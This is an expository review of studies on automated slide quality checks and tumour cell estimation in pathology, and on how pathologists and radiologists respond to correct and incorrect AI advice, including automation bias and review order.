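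PathProfiler's developers compared its verdicts on whole slides with those of three specialist pathologists. They report an area under the curve of 0.987 for usability, which means the program scores a randomly chosen usable slide above a randomly chosen unusable one 98.7% of the time. But the pathologists had judged only about 6% of the 198 slides unusable, and the developers kept 40% of the slides for testing, so the test set contained about five unusable slides. That is too few for a reliable estimate of how often the program would miss one.

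The program also did better on tiles with severe faults. Its area under the curve was 0.99 for severe blur and 0.85 for blur of any degree. Haghighat and colleagues think this is because pathologists agree less about slight faults, many of which are borderline. This suggests that experts' labels are least reliable for the doubtful cases a laboratory would most like to refer for review.

### Seeing an artefact and rejecting the image

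Parreño Centeno and colleagues asked a pathologist from another institution to judge 100 image crops, each about a quarter of a millimetre across. The pathologist didn't know what the annotators or the program had marked. The pathologist and the annotators agreed on whether an artefact was present in all 100 crops. This was a fairly easy test, because artefacts covered at least about 5% of every crop that had any.

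They agreed much less on whether a crop was usable. The pathologist called 43 crops usable, rejected 45 and was uncertain about 12. For the 88 crops with a definite judgement, the researchers applied their rule of at most 1% artefact and at least 50% tissue, first to the annotators' outlines and then to the program's.

| Outlines used | Usable, kept | Usable, excluded (false holds) | Rejected, excluded | Rejected, kept (false passes) |
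|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' | 21 | 22 | 44 | 1 |
| Program's | 25 | 18 | 40 | 5 |

With the annotators' outlines, the rule agreed with the pathologist on 65 of the 88 crops, or 73.9%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The pathologist called 49% of the crops usable and the rule kept 25%. Random verdicts in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time. The rule and the pathologist agreed about 23 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 49. This gives a kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

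The rule disagreed with the pathologist on about a quarter of the crops even when it used artefacts outlined by people. Better artefact detection alone would not fix this, because annotators mark every fold, while a pathologist can often read the tissue around a small one and so calls the image usable.

Agreement was also 73.9% with the program's outlines, but there were five false passes instead of one. If a false pass does much more harm than a false hold, the version with five is much worse, so a laboratory should ask for the counts of false passes and false holds rather than rely on overall agreement or kappa.

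Raising the cut-off to 10% would help only partly. It would admit 21 of the 22 usable crops that the rule excluded, because their artefacts covered 5% to 10% of their area. But the sample contained 41 crops in that range, so the new limit would also admit 20 others. Even if these included all 12 uncertain crops, the pathologist must have rejected at least 8 of the 20. The area affected is only a rough guide to usability, perhaps because a fold across the tumour matters more than the same fold in fat.

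These results come from one pathologist looking at fragments of slides. A second pathologist might have judged them differently, and a reviewer with the whole slide could often look at another part of the tissue.

The right cut-off also depends on how the image will be used. When Parreño Centeno and colleagues trained a program to recognise lung cancer, excluding every tile with any artefact removed about 43% of the tiles but changed the program's accuracy only slightly when the training sets were the same size. But in *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which blur that a pathologist could tolerate led an algorithm to classify about 5% of tumours as benign.

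### One day's biopsies

Borrecho and colleagues tried GrandQC on all 544 biopsy slides from one day at a large Portuguese laboratory. The program ran overnight on a laptop and finished in less than nine hours, taking a median of 24 seconds per slide, so speed is unlikely to prevent a laboratory from checking every biopsy slide. In the median slide, artefacts affected 1.46% of the tissue.

Deciding which slides to refer is harder. The program found at least a trace of artefact on 528 slides (97.1%), but only one slide needed rescanning, because the scanner had joined parts of the image incorrectly. If the laboratory had referred every slide with any artefact, staff would have opened 528 slides to find that one. If it had referred only slides with more than 10% of their tissue affected, they would have opened 67.

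The researchers based that 10% limit partly on a statistical rule for finding outliers in the day's results. Such a rule finds slides that are unusual for the laboratory, which is useful for noticing when a machine has started to produce more folds. But it can flag slides that are still usable, and it can miss bad ones in a laboratory where poor slides are common. The study didn't compare the program's grades with a pathologist's judgement of each slide, so we don't know how many of the 67 flags were right or how many unusable slides fell below the limit.

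None of the slides had pen marks, because the laboratory scans them before a pathologist handles them, but the program detected pen marks on 454 slides (83.5%). Some of these false detections were burnt tissue edges or the ink that marks a surgical margin. Most were tiny, and ignoring any that covered less than 1% of the tissue reduced the number of affected slides to 58.

Borrecho and colleagues conclude that a person has to review each flagged slide to find the cause, because the same artefact can arise at different steps. Blur, for example, may come from the scanner's focus or from the material that holds the cover glass in place. Parreño Centeno and colleagues describe SlideInspect, a program intended to help with this decision, which gives each slide a traffic-light grade and recommends rescanning, remounting or recutting where necessary.

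### How far experts disagree on tumour cell percentage

A second look at the slide can often settle a disagreement about image quality. Disagreements about tumour cell percentage are harder to settle because pathologists usually estimate it at a glance. *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer* explains that this percentage became a key measure of sample quality because it was the most practical way to tell whether a sample held enough tumour DNA, but acknowledges that the assessment can be subjective and inconsistent.

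In *Validation of QuANTUM-derived tumor cell fraction for molecular testing* (2026), Alviano, Pagni and colleagues asked six observers to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 70 ovarian cancer samples. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.28 to 0.63 between pairs of observers. In 39 of the samples, at least two observers differed by 30 percentage points or more. Many of these disagreements involved dead tissue, dense immune cells, or unusual cells at the edge of the tumour.

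Disagreement matters most near the cut-off for the test. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* (Aydın Mericoz, Kulac and Fırat, 2026) compared three pathologists' quick estimates with manual counts in 50 fields from lymph-node smears. Kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. When the count was between 11% and 20%, the pathologists chose the right band in 11 of 18 readings and often guessed too high. They did no better between 51% and 70% (26 of 45), but an error there seldom affects whether the sample goes for sequencing.

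An overestimate near the cut-off can lead to a false negative result, and an underestimate can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Alviano and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Smits and colleagues, whose title states that pathologists' estimates for molecular testing are not accurate.

The largest of these comparisons is the ASTRAL study, *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2025), which included 204 lung cancer samples from routine care in Japan. AstraZeneca employees were among its authors. Local pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells from the glass slides. Three specialists examined scans of the slides separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. A program from the technology company NEC counted the cells.

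The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters always give the same figure, to measure agreement with the committee. It was 0.59 for the local pathologists and 0.65 for the program. The confidence intervals overlap, so the program may not have been better than the local pathologists.

But their errors went in different directions. Compared with the committee, local pathologists overestimated half of the samples and underestimated 32%, while the program overestimated 31% and underestimated half. If the committee was right, the pathologists were more prone to false passes and the program to false holds. A reviewer who raised the program's estimates would sometimes rescue a good sample but could also bring back the overestimates the laboratory had hoped to avoid. In one case, the local pathologist estimated 80%, the committee 20% and the program 25%.

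### Finding a better standard than the expert's eye

A program can't appear more accurate than its reference standard. If a sample contains 18% tumour cells, and the program reports 18% but the expert estimates 30%, the study will count the program's answer as an error. If developers train the program on that expert's estimates, it may learn to overestimate. Using a committee's consensus as the reference can remove individual members' errors, but not errors they share.

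Counting cells manually avoids relying on a rough estimate. Alviano and colleagues had a gynaecological pathologist classify the cells on each slide one by one, at least three months after she had estimated the same slides. Her estimates agreed with her own counts at a weighted kappa of only 0.50, the lowest of the six observers. In the smear study, the pathologist who did the counting had also made quick estimates first, and these matched her counts at a kappa of 0.64. This suggests that counting improves on estimating, but a pathologist who mistakes an inflamed cell for a tumour cell may make the same mistake with either method.

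Counting is also slow. If a pathologist counts 100 randomly chosen cells from a sample with 20% tumour cells, the result will usually fall within about 8 percentage points of the truth. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about 1,500 cells. A count of a few dozen cells can't reliably show whether a sample is just above or below a cut-off.

Alviano and colleagues tested a program called QuANTUM, which had a weighted kappa of 0.73 against the full count. In their table, two of the observers scored higher, at 0.75 and 0.79, which contradicts their conclusion that the program agreed with the count better than any single observer did. At the 30% cut-off for their sequencing test, the program disagreed with the count on 4 of the 70 samples, and the observers each disagreed on between 4 and 10.

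All four of the program's errors were false holds, and it flagged all eight samples that the count placed below 30%. But with only eight such samples, the true miss rate could be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence).

QuANTUM also depends on a person, who marks examples of tumour cells and normal cells on each slide. The program learns from these how to classify the rest. When three people did this separately for ten slides, the results agreed at weighted kappas of 0.60 to 0.64. Alviano and colleagues regard this as evidence that the operator makes little difference, but the agreement is only about as high as that between their best-matched pair of observers, and ten slides are too few to settle the question.

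The sequencing test in this study estimates tumour content from the DNA, which provides a standard that doesn't depend on visual judgement. QuANTUM agreed with this estimate as well as the full manual count did (both 0.63), and the average of the six observers agreed slightly less (0.58). This is better evidence for the program than its agreement with pathologists' estimates. However, the DNA estimate is available only after the laboratory has used the tissue.

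Any laboratory that sequences tumours can make a rougher version of this check. *Tissue management in precision medicine* recommends comparing the estimated tumour cell percentage with the share of DNA reads that carry the mutation. By the formula given earlier, a sample with 60% tumour cells should show the mutation in about 30% of reads. If only 8% of reads carry it, the pathologist may have overestimated the tumour cell percentage. But the mutation may be present in only some of the tumour cells, so a consistent shortfall over many samples would be more convincing than a shortfall in one.

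DNA yield is another objective measure, but it can't show whether a program's percentage was right, because it doesn't distinguish tumour DNA from normal DNA.

Sequencing success is the outcome closest to what the laboratory wants to know, but it detects only some of the failures. In the ASTRAL study, the two multi-gene tests succeeded on 99.2% and 94.5% of samples. Five samples failed. The committee and the program had estimated all five at below 30% tumour cells, whereas the local pathologists had estimated four of them at 30% or more. This seems to favour the program, but all five failures involved RNA, which can also break down in a sample with plenty of tumour, and five cases are too few to tell whether low tumour content or RNA breakdown was the cause.

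A test can also run without technical problems and still miss the mutation. Alviano and colleagues looked for a DNA repair defect that makes certain drugs more effective. The test found it in 38 of the 62 samples with at least 30% tumour cells but in only 1 of the 8 samples below that level. The test may have missed the defect in several of those eight, although the group is small and may have differed in other ways. Researchers would need to repeat the test on better samples from the same patients to find out.

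Some developers train their programs on molecular measurements. *PathQC* (Sinha, Yadav and Sinha, 2025) describes a program that predicts from a slide how intact the tissue's RNA is. Laboratories normally have to use up tissue to measure this. Because the measurement doesn't depend on a pathologist's opinion, the program could in principle learn to recognise damage that pathologists overlook. Sinha and colleagues developed it on normal tissue for sample collections, so it would need separate testing on tumour biopsies.

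### The slides that enter a test

Even with a perfect reference standard, error rates are misleading if the test slides differ from ordinary ones. In the audit by Parreño Centeno and colleagues, about half of the crops with a definite verdict were unusable. Using the program's outlines, the rule excluded 58 crops and was right about 40 of them, or 69%. If only 5% of crops were unusable and the rule made errors at the same rates, about 10% of its exclusions would be right. The real figure would probably be higher, because most usable tissue in routine work has fewer artefacts than the crops in the audit. A laboratory would have to test its own slides to calculate it.

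Tests of diagnostic software often leave out bad slides. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a program for prostate biopsies on 150 slides, and it identified all 109 with cancer. They had excluded slides with too little tissue, incomplete scans or severe artefacts, and two experienced pathologists had checked the quality of every slide. The result is valid for slides that have passed such a check, but we can't infer from it how the program would handle a scan that a quality check had wrongly passed.

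Eleven pathologists read the same 150 slides without seeing the program's output. By majority verdict, they missed two cancers that the program found, while the program wrongly reported cancer on three of the 41 benign slides. If the pathologists had seen the output, they might have found the two cancers or accepted the three false alarms. Testing this requires showing reviewers the output and recording what they change.

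## Experiments on how pathologists respond to an automated tumour cell estimate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The participants did this first unaided, then again two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen.

### Twenty patches, estimated twice

The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician member of staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years' experience. The patches showed breast and bowel cancers and came from three public collections in which individual cells were already labelled, so the researchers could compare each estimate with a known figure.

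The software was a working program, so its mistakes were real. It was trained on one of the breast collections. Its estimates were very accurate on about half of the patches and substantially too high or too low on the rest. Besides the percentage, the screen showed an example tumour cell and an example normal cell, and participants could turn on coloured dots that marked the cells the program had detected.

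Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the patches in each round. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

| Mean error, in percentage points | Alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.55 | 11.74 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.29 | 12.23 |

Participants were more accurate with the software, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The improvement looks larger under the countdown, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

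Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the software's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 were to the correct side and 38 were to the wrong side.

The average error can fall even when such switches do harm, because it also counts improvements on samples far from the threshold. Suppose a pathologist assesses ten samples. Nine contain 60% tumour cells, and for each of these the pathologist first estimates 80%, sees the software's correct figure of 60% and settles on 70%. The tenth contains 40%. The pathologist first estimates 35%, sees a wrong figure of 5% and settles on 20%. The mean error falls from 18.5 points to 11, but the pathologist now rejects a sample with enough tumour cells.

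In the experiment, the 38 wrong switches ended about 24 points from the truth on average, but they had little effect on the overall mean because they were only 7% of the estimates.

The split of 29 to 38 is weak evidence of net harm. If right and wrong switches were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The split also depends on the threshold, so a laboratory that accepts samples with 10% tumour cells for next-generation sequencing would have to recount the switches at 10% and might find a different balance.

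### How much weight the pathologists gave the software

Anchoring is the pull of a number already seen on the estimate a person then gives. Psychologists often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 20%, sees an automated estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

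Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to predict participants' final estimates from their first estimates and the software's. On average, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's had a weight of 0.44. The software's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. If we ignore the regression's constant term, a pathologist who first says 30% and then sees 10% would end at about 21%, which would move the sample from above the 25% threshold to below it.

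Giving the two estimates nearly equal weight was reasonable overall, although the researchers treat this pull as a bias. It makes sense to give a second opinion about half the weight if it is as accurate as one's own and its errors are independent, because averaging then cancels some of the errors. The software was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234.

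Participants could also partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the software's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own and 0.30 when it was worse. Ideally they would have given the worse estimates much less weight than 0.30, but they couldn't be certain which ones those were.

All of these weights may be too high, because people change their estimates on a second look even without advice. Suppose a patch contains 40% tumour cells, and a pathologist first says 60% and two weeks later says 45%, without having seen the software's estimate of 42%. The formula still gives a weight of 15/18, or 0.83. The regression has the same problem, because the pathologist's second estimate and the software's estimate both tend towards the true value and would be related even if the pathologist never saw the software's figure.

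The experiment had no group that estimated the patches twice without software, which would have shown how large this effect is. Re-estimation is less likely to explain the weight of 0.30 on poor advice, because moving towards a poor estimate often meant moving away from the truth.

To compare participants, the researchers used a version of the weight that always lies between 0 and 1, which they called automation reliance. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, and rose by 0.08 for each extra point in the assisted one.

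This suggests that senior pathologists are less easily swayed, which helps only when the software is wrong. However, only two participants had less than five years' experience. The measure also ignores the direction of a change, so a pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees the software's estimate of 50% and then changes to 20% has a reliance of 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. Less experienced participants may therefore seem more reliant partly because their estimates vary more. Participants could also seem more reliant when hurried, for the same reason.

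The link with confidence in the assisted estimates is also hard to interpret. Participants rated their confidence after entering each estimate, so agreeing with the software may have made them more confident.

### What the 7% figure measures

In a negative consultation, a person gives up a correct first judgement for a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 negative consultations by all 560 assisted estimates and called the result, about 7%, the automation bias rate. They had already published this figure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). The participants were estimating patches from research collections, and no patient's result depended on their estimates, although an article in the trade magazine The Pathologist quotes a report that describes the figure as "real patients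 receiving wrong answers".

Many of the 560 estimates could not have become negative consultations, because the software was right or the participant was wrong to begin with. A laboratory needs to know how often pathologists give up a correct judgement when the software is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues don't report this rate, although they have published the participants' data. If the software was on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 patches, and participants were first right in 80% of those 140 estimates, there would be 112 correct judgements to give up. The 38 negative consultations would then give a rate of 34%.

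Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% is within the 6% to 11% range an earlier review found in other medical fields, and suggest that automation bias is therefore fairly consistent across settings. But a rate based on all decisions depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how people respond, so similar rates could come from different behaviour.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both rates, but for diagnosis rather than specimen adequacy. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital read 658 lung cases with and without software, at least four weeks apart, and half of them used the software first. The software was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 34 of those 120, the same pathologist was right without the software, and in 12 of those 34,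 the pathologist gave the software's wrong answer when using it.

Outside pathology, *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) also reports the more useful rate, for clinicians who classified laryngeal disease before and after seeing an audio-based program's answer.

| Study | Judgement | Correct answers given up for wrong advice, as a share of all assisted readings | As a share of readings where the software was wrong and the person was right without it |
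|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour cell percentage | 38 of 560 (7%) | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues | Lung diagnosis | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* | Laryngeal disease | 24 of 800 (3%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |

By the first measure, the lung software looks about 30 times safer than the tumour cell program, mainly because it was rarely wrong. When it was wrong, pathologists abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time. That figure is imprecise because the 120 readings in which the software was wrong came from only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists.

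Some of the 38 switches in the tumour cell experiment may also have been ordinary changes of mind. Suppose a patch contains 35% tumour cells, and pathologists' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of the estimates will fall below a 25% threshold. If 28 pathologists estimate the patch twice without software, three or four of them will be right the first time and wrong the second. If the software's estimate were on the wrong side of the threshold for four such patches, these changes would produce about 15 apparent negative consultations.

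Pathologists sometimes give a wrong answer after a right one without being misled by the software. In the lung trial, 32 readings were right without the software and wrong with it, but the software's answer was correct in 20 of those. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a similar lung diagnosis experiment with four pathologists and defines an error as "AI-induced" whenever a reading is right without the software and wrong with it. By that definition, all 32 errors in the lung trial would count as AI-induced.

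The reference standard can also change the result. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 51 people judged X-ray images with AI advice. They wrongly followed the AI 354 times if the researchers counted a borderline grade as negative, and 533 times if they counted it as positive. Tumour cell counts near the cut-off have the same problem. If an expert relabels a few cells and the count rises from 24% to 26%, every participant's verdict on that patch switches between right and wrong.

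Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

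A countdown on each image also differs from the time pressure of a normal working day, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. The participants were volunteers who saw small patches without the rest of the slide or any clinical information. They may have taken less care than they would with a patient's biopsy. But the program they saw was often badly wrong, which could have made them more alert than pathologists whose program is nearly always right.

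### When the software repeats the pathologist's mistake

A count of negative consultations leaves out cases in which the pathologist was already wrong and the software made a similar error. For example, if a sample contains 20% tumour cells, the pathologist estimates 40% and the software gives 45%, the pathologist may feel reassured and send the sample for sequencing.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in data from the same 28 participants. They call it confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They first found that the further the software's estimate was from a participant's initial estimate, the further the participant's final estimate was from the software's. As they acknowledge, this would also happen if participants gave the software's estimate the same weight every time.

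They therefore compared the weights directly, using only cases in which both the first and the final estimate were more than 5 points wrong. In 78 of these, the software's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. Here the software's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's own had 0.25. In 139 other cases, the software's estimate was more than 15 points away, and the weights were 0.43 for the software's estimate and 0.47 for the participant's. Participants were also more confident when the software's estimate was close to their own (3.87 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.24).

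The researchers regard this as confirmation bias, but the evidence is weak. The weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.43 could easily be chance, and they report no test of this difference. They also left out cases in which the final estimate was nearly correct, which excludes participants who saw the software make the same mistake they had and corrected their estimate anyway.

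It is also reasonable to be more confident when a second opinion agrees. Two matching estimates are usually better evidence than one, unless both are wrong for the same reason, such as mistaking inflamed cells for tumour.

The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen the effect, but under time pressure, acceptance of the advice was slightly less strongly linked to how close it was to the pathologist's own estimate. They suggest that people in a hurry may follow the software whether or not it agrees with them.

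### What pathologists accept from diagnostic software

Most other experiments in pathology concern diagnosis, where the answer is a category rather than a percentage. The lung trial by Guo and colleagues is the most informative because we can use it to estimate how often reviewers correct the software and how often they wrongly overrule it.

When the software was wrong, pathologists who saw its answer were right in 26 of 120 readings (22%), close to the 20% assumed in the worked example for reviewers who tend to defer. But without the software, the same pathologists were right in only 34 of the 120 readings (28%), far below the 80% assumed for independent reviewers. The cases the software got wrong were mostly difficult for people too, so pathologists would have caught only a few more of its mistakes if its answer had been hidden.

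Guo and colleagues report that pathologists adopted the software's wrong answer in 93 readings, or 77.5% of those where it was wrong. That percentage overstates the software's influence, because in 81 of the 93 readings the pathologist was also wrong without it.

Pathologists made many more errors by not following the software when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. In 797 readings, the software was right and the pathologist was wrong without it. The pathologist was still wrong in 324 of these (41%) when shown the correct answer. In another 20 readings where the software was right, the pathologist was right alone but wrong with the software. In total, pathologists overruled a correct answer 344 times and corrected a wrong one 26 times. They were right in 83.2% of readings alone and 91.7% with the software, but the software was right in 97.7%.

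Reviewing fewer cases would have produced better results in this trial. All 15 of the software's errors were among the 242 cases in which its confidence was lowest. If pathologists had reviewed only those 242 and accepted the software's answer on the rest, about 95% of readings would have been right, which is better than reviewing everything but still worse than the software alone. The result might differ at another hospital, where the software could be less accurate, or in routine work, where pathologists can order another stain when they doubt an answer.

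In *iSight* (2026), pathologists scored immunohistochemistry slides, on which antibody stains show where a protein is present. When their first score differed from the software's, they switched to the software's answer in 34% of cases for the stain's location, 28% for its intensity and 21% for its quantity. In a second collection of slides, the rates were between 18% and 21%. The paper presents these rates as evidence that pathologists can evaluate the software's suggestions critically, but the rates don't separate good suggestions from bad ones. Pathologists who accepted a quarter of the suggestions at random would produce similar figures.

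In the laryngeal study, when clinicians disagreed with the program, they adopted its answer 39% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the clinicians may have been little better than chance at choosing which advice to follow.

Software can strongly influence pathologists' diagnoses even when their overall accuracy barely changes. In *Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2019), eleven pathologists distinguished between two types of liver cancer. They were right 89% of the time alone and 91% with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. But correct output multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, while incorrect output multiplied them by 0.25. A pathologist who is right 89% of the time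 alone would therefore be right about 97% of the time with correct output and 67% with incorrect output.

For a similar reason, a laboratory can't use agreement alone to show that its pathologists' reviews are accurate. People who see the same wrong answer may also agree more. In the reader study of breast diagnosis and response to treatment described in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), agreement between pathologists rose from moderate to almost perfect, and their accuracy also improved.

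In *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), a small study of tumour grading, pathologists graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with an AI system and 7 of 12 with an ordinary viewer. The three incorrect grades with the system were all too low. The researchers found that the pathologists had spent most of their effort on the evidence the system had highlighted and had missed features it had failed to detect. In an adequacy check, a reviewer who looks only at the cells a program has marked may correct some labels but miss a group of unmarked tumour cells elsewhere in the biopsy.

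## Experiments on when reviewers see the AI result and how many cases they review

Most of the controlled experiments on these questions come from radiology. Radiologists and laboratory reviewers both have to decide whether to accept a program's verdict shown beside an image, so they probably follow or ignore it in similar ways. The size of the effects may differ, because a laboratory can often check a doubtful image against the glass slide or rescan the slide, while a radiologist may have only the image.

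### Recording an answer before seeing the software's

A laboratory can show reviewers the software's output from the start (AI-first) or only after they have recorded their own answer (human-first). *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist decided which of 33 findings were present in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven worked AI-first. The other eight worked human-first and could change their answers after seeing the software's. The software gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more.

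When the software flagged a finding, AI-first readers marked it as present 71% of the time and human-first readers 65%. The researchers also looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree, where the reference standard is most reliable. There, the readers' accuracy depended on whether the software was right:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 96% | 62% |
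| Human-first | 94% | 66% |

Human-first readers followed wrong advice less often, but they also benefited less from right advice. Both effects occur because people who have recorded an answer need a reason to change it. They can't know in advance which advice is wrong, so they resist all of it. The human-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers that differed from the software's.

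If we take these figures at face value, AI-first does 2 points better than human-first when the software is right and 4 points worse when it is wrong, so it produces more correct answers if the software is right more than two-thirds of the time. But if the software is right 90% of the time, human-first would still do less harm, despite producing more errors, if following a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The figures are too imprecise to settle the choice, since the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

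The order made little difference when the software raised no flag. AI-first readers marked 7% of unflagged findings as present and human-first readers marked 8%, a difference that could be due to chance. An unflagged finding is the closest parallel to a pass in a quality check. If a laboratory makes reviewers answer before seeing the AI result, they may therefore release more flagged specimens without catching many more false passes.

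The order also mattered less for urgent findings. AI-first readers accepted 76% of the flags for non-urgent findings, compared with 65% for human-first readers, but the two groups hardly differed on findings that needed immediate care (67% and 65%). The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. If this pattern holds in laboratories, the order would matter more for routine checks of blur than for deciding whether a patient needs another biopsy.

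Answering first did not seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

Reviewers in a laboratory might change their answers more often than these veterinary radiologists did. The clinicians in the laryngeal study also answered first, and they adopted the program's answer in 30% to 39% of disagreements. The radiologists had 33 answers to reconsider for each image, whereas a pathologist who has entered one tumour cell percentage can easily change it.

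A third arrangement is to show the software's answer only when it differs from the reviewer's. In the veterinary experiment, this would have hidden the software's answer for nearly nine findings in ten. It would save reading time, but reviewers would soon learn that no message means the software agrees, which might reassure them when both had made the same mistake. And if reviewers change only 5% of their answers that differ from the software's, the messages will lead them to correct few errors.

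Some breast screening programmes send disagreements to a further reading, called arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) describes a trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which software replaced one of two radiologists. The programme found as many cancers, but arbitration rose by 38%. In another evaluation, by Marinovich and colleagues, arbitration rose by 11% but total human readings fell by 41%. A laboratory that compares software with a technician in this way should therefore set aside a pathologist's time for the disagreements.

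The same 2026 paper tested whether it matters if the first opinion comes from AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI, perhaps because reviewers are more willing to overrule a program than a colleague. But final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

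### Experienced readers and wrong advice

The best-known experiment on wrong advice in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, summarises its design and results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

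| Readers | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how many readers would have been right with no suggestion. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping readers.

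*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a more recent experiment, found less effect on experts. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that AI errors don't affect experts.

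These were false alarms. A false pass is more like wrong reassurance, which can stop people from looking at all. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If the word "adequate" has the same effect on technicians, they may never look at the part of the scan where a core is missing.

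A laboratory can't apply the percentages directly. Dratsch and colleagues made almost a third of the later suggestions wrong, whereas in the worked example only one pass in 180 is wrong. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct passes might trust the software more than radiologists who had seen ten correct suggestions. But the results suggest that appointing senior staff as reviewers won't be enough to keep reviewers from deferring to the software.

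### Keeping the AI result on file

Reviewers may also follow software because they worry about how a disagreement will look later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* with 90 chest X-rays, half showing lung cancer. Radiologists read all 90 in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI result in the first session. In the later sessions they saw "normal" or "abnormal" beside each image, and the researchers had made 12 of these results wrong.

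In one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session the result stayed on file and a box outlined the suspicious area on each image marked "abnormal". The researchers analyzed five radiologists' answers and excluded those of a sixth, who had not fully believed the cover story.

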